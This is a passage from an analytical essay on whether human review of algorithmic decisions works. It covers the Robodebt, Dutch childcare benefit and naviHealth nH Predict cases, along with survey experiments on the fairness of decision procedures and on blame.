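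The Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017 after public criticism. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the investigation, and in April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating lawfully. It continued until September 2019, when the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with the law.

Robodebt is a problem for Green's proposal that an elected body should approve an algorithm before an agency uses it. Ministers approved the scheme, but they relied on a document that left out its main flaw. Green also wants the public to see the agency's report. That might have helped, because a welfare lawyer would probably have asked how a yearly figure could show what someone earned in one fortnight.

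In the notices, the department asked recipients to explain themselves, though it had no good evidence itself. Albanese's statement as prime minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the Royal Commission as writing that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". SBS News reports that the scheme was linked to several suicides.

### Dutch officials who saw a score without reasons

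The Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of inaccuracy, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains. When a family got a high score, an official had to review the file before the authority made a decision, but received no information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

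The official therefore knew that the system had flagged the file but not where to look for a problem. Tom Weller could at least have compared the fraud score with the bank summary. A Dutch reviewer could search a family's whole file for anything wrong, and such a search may well turn up a late form or a missing signature. The authority demanded that many parents repay tens of thousands of euros, in some cases after small mistakes.

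The missing reasons also hid discrimination. The system flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, and reviewers who did not know this could not object to it. Even reviewers who made no errors would not have prevented all of the harm. Suppose one family in ten makes a mistake, whatever its nationality, and the model sends reviewers 300 of every 1,000 non-Dutch families but only 100 of every 1,000 Dutch ones. If the model picks families at random within each group, the reviewers will find 30 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second. Every finding is correct, but non-Dutch families are three times as likely to lose money for the same mistake. According to Amnesty International, the model also learned from experience, which reinforced the pattern. If it learned from what reviewers found, their accurate work would have made it look more reliable.

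In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote a memo concluding that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice.

### A doctor's decision and an algorithm's date

Many older Americans get Medicare, their public health insurance, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. After a hospital stay, a plan may pay for nursing home care until the patient can manage without it. The company naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020, uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate when that will be. The tool compares the patient with a database of six million earlier patients and produces a target date for leaving. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the tool in 2023 for the health publication STAT, in articles collected on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

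Of the four cases, this one has the most human review in its formal procedure. A case manager gathers the medical records, runs the tool and can recommend a longer stay. A doctor employed by naviHealth then decides whether payment continues. But internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman show that case managers had to keep their patients' stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days in 2022, and within 1 per cent in 2023. Under the 2023 target, if the tool predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101 days.

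A case manager who made every recommendation correctly could still easily miss such a target. Suppose she has 100 patients with an average prediction of 17 days, and the predictions are right on average, but individual stays typically differ from them by about 8 days. Her patients should use about 1,700 days in total, but chance alone would typically move that total by about 80 days, and the 1 per cent target allows her only 17 extra. She would miss it about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent under the old target. Since she cannot control how fast people heal, she can try to meet the target by asking for fewer extensions.

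UnitedHealth denies that it gives staff incentives to use the tool to deny care. It says that doctors decide according to Medicare's rules, that the target was one of several performance measures, and that managers did not apply it to individual patients. Former case managers described the target differently. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said supervisors held her personally to the 3 per cent target and then the 1 per cent one.

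The doctors could in principle correct all this, since they had the full file and the authority to extend a stay. In 2021, however, employees complained that doctors were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said it was not aware of these complaints and that it trains doctors to read every document. Case managers also had little time. One, who had 27 patients and had 40 during a recent week, said it was impossible to process everything correctly.

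In a training document, naviHealth told case managers that if a nurse argued a patient was not safe to leave, they should point out that the prediction was based on similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said the document was meant to draw out evidence from nursing homes. That would be a reasonable use of the question if case managers were free to accept a good answer.

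Patients found it hard to learn who had decided and why. The tool predicted that Frances Walter, who was 85 and had a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer, a different company that used naviHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day, although her notes showed that she was in severe pain and could not dress herself. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that she was owed thousands of dollars. Christine Huberty, a lawyer for such patients, said they never saw the tool's report, but naviHealth said it routinely shared the findings. Lynch, who met the patients, told families that she was only a messenger and that a doctor made the final decision. That doctor might not have read what Lynch wrote.

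These accounts come partly from anonymous former employees, who may have been unusually unhappy with the company. A lawsuit's claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate refers to the share of appealed denials that were reversed, as HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains. According to the same lawsuit, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, so the figure does not establish the error rate across all denials.

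The US health department inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* has better figures for a related decision, whether to admit a patient to a nursing home at all. It covers requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 18 per cent of refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those. About 17 per cent of all refusals were therefore reversed, and the true share of wrong refusals could be far higher because most were never appealed. The insurers reversed 97 per cent of the appealed refusals made by naviHealth. Some reversals may have followed new medical evidence. The figures do not show what reviewers read before refusing, so they cannot settle whether the doctors deferred to the tool.

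Two families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and the judge has let their contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the court may eventually decide whether it kept that promise. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and doctors, and of how its internal AI board reviewed the tool. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code. This seems the right priority, because nobody could tell from the code whether a doctor was free to disagree with the tool.

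The families also argue that customers overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the claims review they had paid for (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). If they win on this argument, a token reviewer would cost an insurer money even in cases where the denial was correct. In September 2026, the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine (*Minute Entry*, 2026), which can prevent customers from claiming damages over prices filed with a regulator. In May 2026, the court gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected customers and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may have changed, since Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order from 18 September.

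### What selection by scandal hides

Governments do not set up official inquiries into agencies whose caseworkers catch the software's mistakes, so inquiries cannot show how often human review fails. Suppose 100 agencies rely on human review, it fails in 10 of them, and two of those failures become scandals. Inquiries into those two would find that review failed in both, but they would find the same if review had failed in 90 of the 100 agencies.

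Scandals also make software look worse in comparison with people. MiDAS made the same kind of mistake thousands of times, so a lawyer with several clients could recognise a pattern. If forty caseworkers each misjudged a few claims for different reasons, the total harm might be as large, but the complaints would show no common pattern. An official inquiry would then be less likely, and a court may have no single rule to strike down.

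Some software errors stay hidden too. Robodebt's victims knew about it because they received a demand for money, but no letter told Joan Pickard that her daughter's arrival entitled her to a larger benefit. She could go on being underpaid for years without knowing it.

An inquiry can find some hidden errors by looking beyond the people who complained, as Michigan's review did.

### Who bore the consequences

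In each case, the people subject to the decision were the first to be harmed. Michigan took wages and tax refunds, then later refunded 20.8 million dollars and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Some claimants sued for further damages. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek money from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state agreed to a 20-million-dollar settlement later that year. The money came from the public, not from whoever had decided that the computer could make findings alone. Gray, who had helped to expose the problem, later became the agency's director.

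Individuals faced more consequences over Robodebt. The Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times, and it publicly named two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon (Wong, in *Calls for 'blinkered' robodebt officials to face music*). Those still in the public service kept their jobs but were demoted or fined, while the commission could not penalise those who had left, according to Information Age. The government had already suspended Campbell without pay from a later defence job, the Northern Daily Leader reported.

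The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which in 2026 found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, who had authorised work on the proposal as a minister and later became prime minister. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to investigators could not be used in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

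An inquiry can force people to answer questions, but it may then be impossible to use their answers to punish them. Even with this power, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had so little direct evidence of what had happened that it relied heavily on emails, briefs and other documents.

The most visible consequence in the Netherlands was the resignation of Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry and two months before an election. His party won, and he led the next government. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. By resigning, the government publicly acknowledged how serious the harm was, but families did not learn from the resignation who had reviewed their files or why that person had found against them.

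No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth did anything wrong in the nH Predict case, but Lynch lost her job. She said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. By her account, she was in a version of Elish's moral crumple zone, punished partly because her patients stayed longer than the system had predicted.

In these four examples, human review of individual cases did not lead to more personal accountability. The scheme that removed human review in its main version led to the most findings against named officials, who had designed, approved or defended the scheme rather than reviewed files. Investigators could identify them because they had written proposals and answered the Ombudsman's questions. The Dutch reviewers and the naviHealth doctors had more direct power over individual cases, but their role mostly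 made it harder to tell who had made the decision.

Four cases cannot prove a general rule, and Robodebt received far more official scrutiny than a private insurer has. If the Minnesota records show which doctors read the files and which simply accepted the predicted date, individual reviewers could still have to explain themselves.

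## Whom the public trusts and blames

Joan Pickard's suspension letter said that an officer had reviewed her claim. This might make her more willing to accept the decision. It might also give her someone to blame once she learns the decision was wrong. The two effects need not go together, because people can think a procedure is fair and still blame the official who made a mistake in it.

### Whether a human reviewer makes a decision acceptable

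Naomi Aoki ran an online experiment in Japan on the first effect. According to the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*, it concerned how much public trust in AI depends on assuring people that humans still take part in decisions. People given this assurance learn that a human is involved, but not what the human does. Pickard's agency could truthfully give the same assurance about Tom Weller.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, varied the human's role in government decisions. They asked 1,598 Americans, recruited online, to rate procedures from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). Each participant read about three decisions: where police should search people for weapons, which applicants a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. They randomly assigned each participant one of four procedures for all three decisions. Participants also rated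 how accurate they expected the assessments to be.

| Who decides | Average fairness | Average expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Official with an algorithm, who always analyses the case too | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Official without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Official who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People preferred an official who used an algorithm and also studied every case. But the differences were modest, and even the algorithm alone scored above the scale's midpoint of 4.

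The third row shows the condition closest to rubber-stamping. Participants read that the official would only "sometimes" analyse the case, yet they rated the procedure almost as fair as a decision by an official without an algorithm. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that people see the two as equally fair. That is slightly too strong, since an experiment of this size could easily miss a difference of 0.2 points.

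Pickard's agency might do even better, because it did not tell her how little Weller did. If she took "an officer has reviewed your claim" to mean that someone had studied her file, she would probably have judged the procedure as people judged the one in the first row.

Two Dutch-led studies of how people react to decisions about individuals reached different results. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about an algorithm that approved loans for a holiday or a home. In some versions, a person checked the cases in which the algorithm was unsure. This human check had no detectable effect on how fair people found the process or the information that applicants received. Explanations improved ratings of the information, and a right to contest the decision improved ratings of the process. An unplanned further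 analysis suggested that a human checker might even make the process look less consistent and more biased.

The second study, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), found a large effect. Its 223 participants read about a city looking for illegal holiday rentals, a task for which Amsterdam had proposed an algorithm. Some read that the software would send warning letters by itself, and others that it would only flag properties and a civil servant would evaluate each one and decide. People rated the second procedure about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale, more than twice the largest gap in the American experiment.

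The person's role may explain the difference, as Yurrita and colleagues suggest. The civil servant made every decision, while the loan checker only supervised an algorithm that made most of them. But the studies differed in other ways too. Property owners cannot choose another city government the way borrowers can try another bank. The rental study asked people to rate the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity before they rated fairness, which may have drawn their attention to the civil servant. An experiment that changed only the role would test the explanation better.

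The rental study also gives some evidence about expertise, though the researchers did not vary the civil servant's qualifications. Each extra point in the rating for ability was associated with a fairness rating 0.42 points higher, and each extra point for integrity with one 0.63 points higher. Benevolence made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for the other two. People may therefore care more about whether a reviewer is competent and principled than whether she is kind. However, someone who already likes a procedure may rate everything about it highly.

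Most of these participants only imagined the decision. A person who pictures a warning letter about a holiday flat may react differently from someone who has lost seven weeks of food money.

### Blame for following or rejecting advice

In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) gave 2,765 Americans a story about a judge who sentenced a repeat drunk driver to probation instead of prison. The driver then killed a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. In one version, the judge decided alone. In the others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had advised the judge, who either followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 10, how much they blamed the judge.

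People blamed a judge who had advice from an algorithm slightly more than a judge who decided alone, whether the judge followed the advice or rejected it. The researchers had expected less blame for following the algorithm and more for rejecting it. Blame rose by about 9 per cent of the scale when the judge followed the algorithm and 6 per cent when the judge rejected it, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Whether the advice came from software or a person also made no significant difference. When the algorithm had wrongly recommended probation, people blamed it too, but this did not reduce the blame they put on the judge.

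A second experiment with 1,423 people found smaller increases in blame, which could have been due to chance. So the evidence that an algorithm attracts extra blame is weak, but there is better evidence that following one gives a judge little or no protection from public blame. Some participants thought a judge who followed the advice should have relied more on personal judgement, and they blamed the judge more. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about two-thirds of the increase among people who read about such a judge, though the whole increase in that experiment was only about 2.6 per cent of the scale.

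People's attitudes to experts mattered more. When the judge had rejected the algorithm's advice, those who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33 per cent more than those who trusted experts least. The public may therefore disagree about whether an official who overrides software acted sensibly.

This seems to conflict with the behaviour of Kentucky's judges, who apparently treated a recommendation as protection from blame. But the judges may be wrong about the public, or they may worry more about a newspaper or an election opponent than about an ordinary reader. Neither study observed those pressures directly. The story also concerned only a mistake of leniency. Weller mistakenly stopped an honest woman's payment, and people may judge an official who followed software differently when the mistake harms the person the software flagged.

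### Whether people blame the software too

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, distinguished several meanings of responsibility. They ran two experiments using real bail cases from Florida, with about 200 Americans in each. Participants rated an AI or a human who had advised a judge in the first experiment, and an AI or a human judge who had made the decision in the second. Each participant considered eight defendants.

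People blamed the AI and the human about equally in both experiments, but they blamed neither much. Blame and a duty to compensate victims were the kinds of responsibility they assigned least. They held humans more responsible for carrying out the task and protecting the people it affected, and they thought humans had more authority and skill. The judge in the first experiment always followed the advice, but participants rated only the adviser, so the results cannot show whether an AI adviser reduces the blame placed on a judge, which is what Ozer and colleagues tested.

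Participants agreed most strongly that whoever gave the advice or made the decision should justify it. They expected this as much of an AI judge as of a human judge, and almost as much of an AI adviser as of a human adviser. Many people evidently think software should give reasons even though it cannot be punished.

Lima and colleagues' theoretical paper on explanations raised the worry that if software gives reasons, people might start to treat it as the culprit. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested this and found that making an AI system explainable did not change how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. People blamed designers and users more when they thought about how unfair or harmful the outcome was. So the public can blame people other than the last person in the process, at least when a questionnaire names them, whereas Pickard's letter mentioned only an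 officer.

### Feeling responsible without control

Whether reviewers feel responsible also matters, because an official who feels no responsibility has less reason to check. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each emergency, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. An AI system blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

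Overseers with a single available action felt much less responsible for a crash. The other three groups did not differ significantly. Nobody held the system's developer more responsible to make up for this.

Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible when they have a meaningful choice, and they warn designers against offering choices that exist only for show. In the last emergency of their study, every available action led to a crash, so even a person with six options could not have prevented it. Yet people with several options felt more responsible than those with one. They had also made more mistakes in the first nine rounds, so they may partly have been thinking of crashes they could have avoided. But if the appearance of a choice is enough to make people feel responsible, an official may feel responsible for a result that somebody else has already decided.

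Weller has two options on his screen, and based on this evidence he would probably feel responsible for Pickard's suspension. Feeling responsible does not give him time to read her file, nor does it make him accountable in Bovens's sense, which requires having to answer to someone.

Public blame can be just as far from accountability. Thousands of people blamed the judge in the drunk-driving story, but nobody asked the judge for reasons. Ozer and colleagues also found no effect of the advice on whether participants would vote for the judge. Pickard could stay angry with Weller for years without Weller ever having to explain why he ignored the hospital's letter, while the official who chose the threshold might have to defend it before a committee that Pickard has never heard of. Blame surveys help predict who will be criticized after a scandal. To find out who has to answer for a decision,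 we need to know who can demand the records and what happens if the answers are bad.

### Why trust is weak evidence that review works

Suppose software gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and an agency adds a reviewer who approves everything, so all 100 errors remain. If the public reacts as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants did, the average fairness rating would rise from about 4.6 to 4.8 when the agency admits that the reviewer usually follows the software, and could rise to 5.2 if people believe that the reviewer studies every case. The agency can therefore gain trust by describing the review more favorably, without correcting any errors.

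Trust can also fail to reflect a real improvement. If the human checker in the loan study had corrected half of the algorithm's errors, participants would not have known, because they saw only a description of the procedure. Without information about errors, people have to guess how useful a reviewer is, and the American participants guessed that an official who always analyses the case would make an algorithm's assessments more accurate. That may have been true of the Colorado child-protection teams, but most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than the algorithm they overrode. An agency cannot tell from a high rating for human review which of these groups its own staff resemble.

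### When the trust would be deserved

Defenders of human review can reply that legitimacy matters even if the reviewer corrects no errors. Research on procedural justice, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite, links fair treatment to people's willingness to obey the law and cooperate with officials. For example, claimants who expect unfair treatment from a benefits agency may stop reporting changes in their income. In a democracy, people's views about how the government should treat them also deserve some weight in themselves.

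The experiments give this reply some support. People's dislike of decisions made by an algorithm alone hardly changed when the researchers accounted for how accurate people expected each procedure to be. People seem to object to something besides mistakes, perhaps that nobody has considered their case. Showing them that the software is accurate would not fully answer their objection.

But an empty check does not answer it either. If Pickard wants someone to consider her circumstances, Weller's signature only makes her believe that someone has. She might cooperate while she believes this, but she would have good reason to feel deceived when she learned the truth at her appeal. The argument from legitimacy therefore supports having a person really consider a case, even where software would make fewer mistakes, but it does not support having a reviewer mainly to reassure people.

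The agency deserves this trust only if its description of the review is true and the reviewer has the time and authority to change the outcome. If the agency says that reviewers catch errors, it should publish how many planted errors they catch and how often they overturn correct recommendations. If it says only that someone will consider each person's circumstances, it should be able to show that someone did. Keeping either promise takes staff time, and participants in the loan study recognised that human involvement can delay decisions.

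The people affected also need a way to use the review. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that people wanted help understanding a decision, support in contesting it, and a proper account of who was responsible. For Pickard, such help could include someone telling her which document would settle the matter, which would have been useful even if Weller had made the same mistake.

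An agency could test whether its claimants' trust depends on how good the review is. It could randomly give some of them the usual sentence about an officer and others the true figures on how long officers spend and how many errors they catch. If trust is much lower among those who see the figures, the usual sentence has been leading claimants to trust the review more than they should. In Pickard's case, an accurate letter would have said that an officer approved the software's recommendation after less than a minute. If the agency would be embarrassed to send that letter, it should give Weller fewer files to review.
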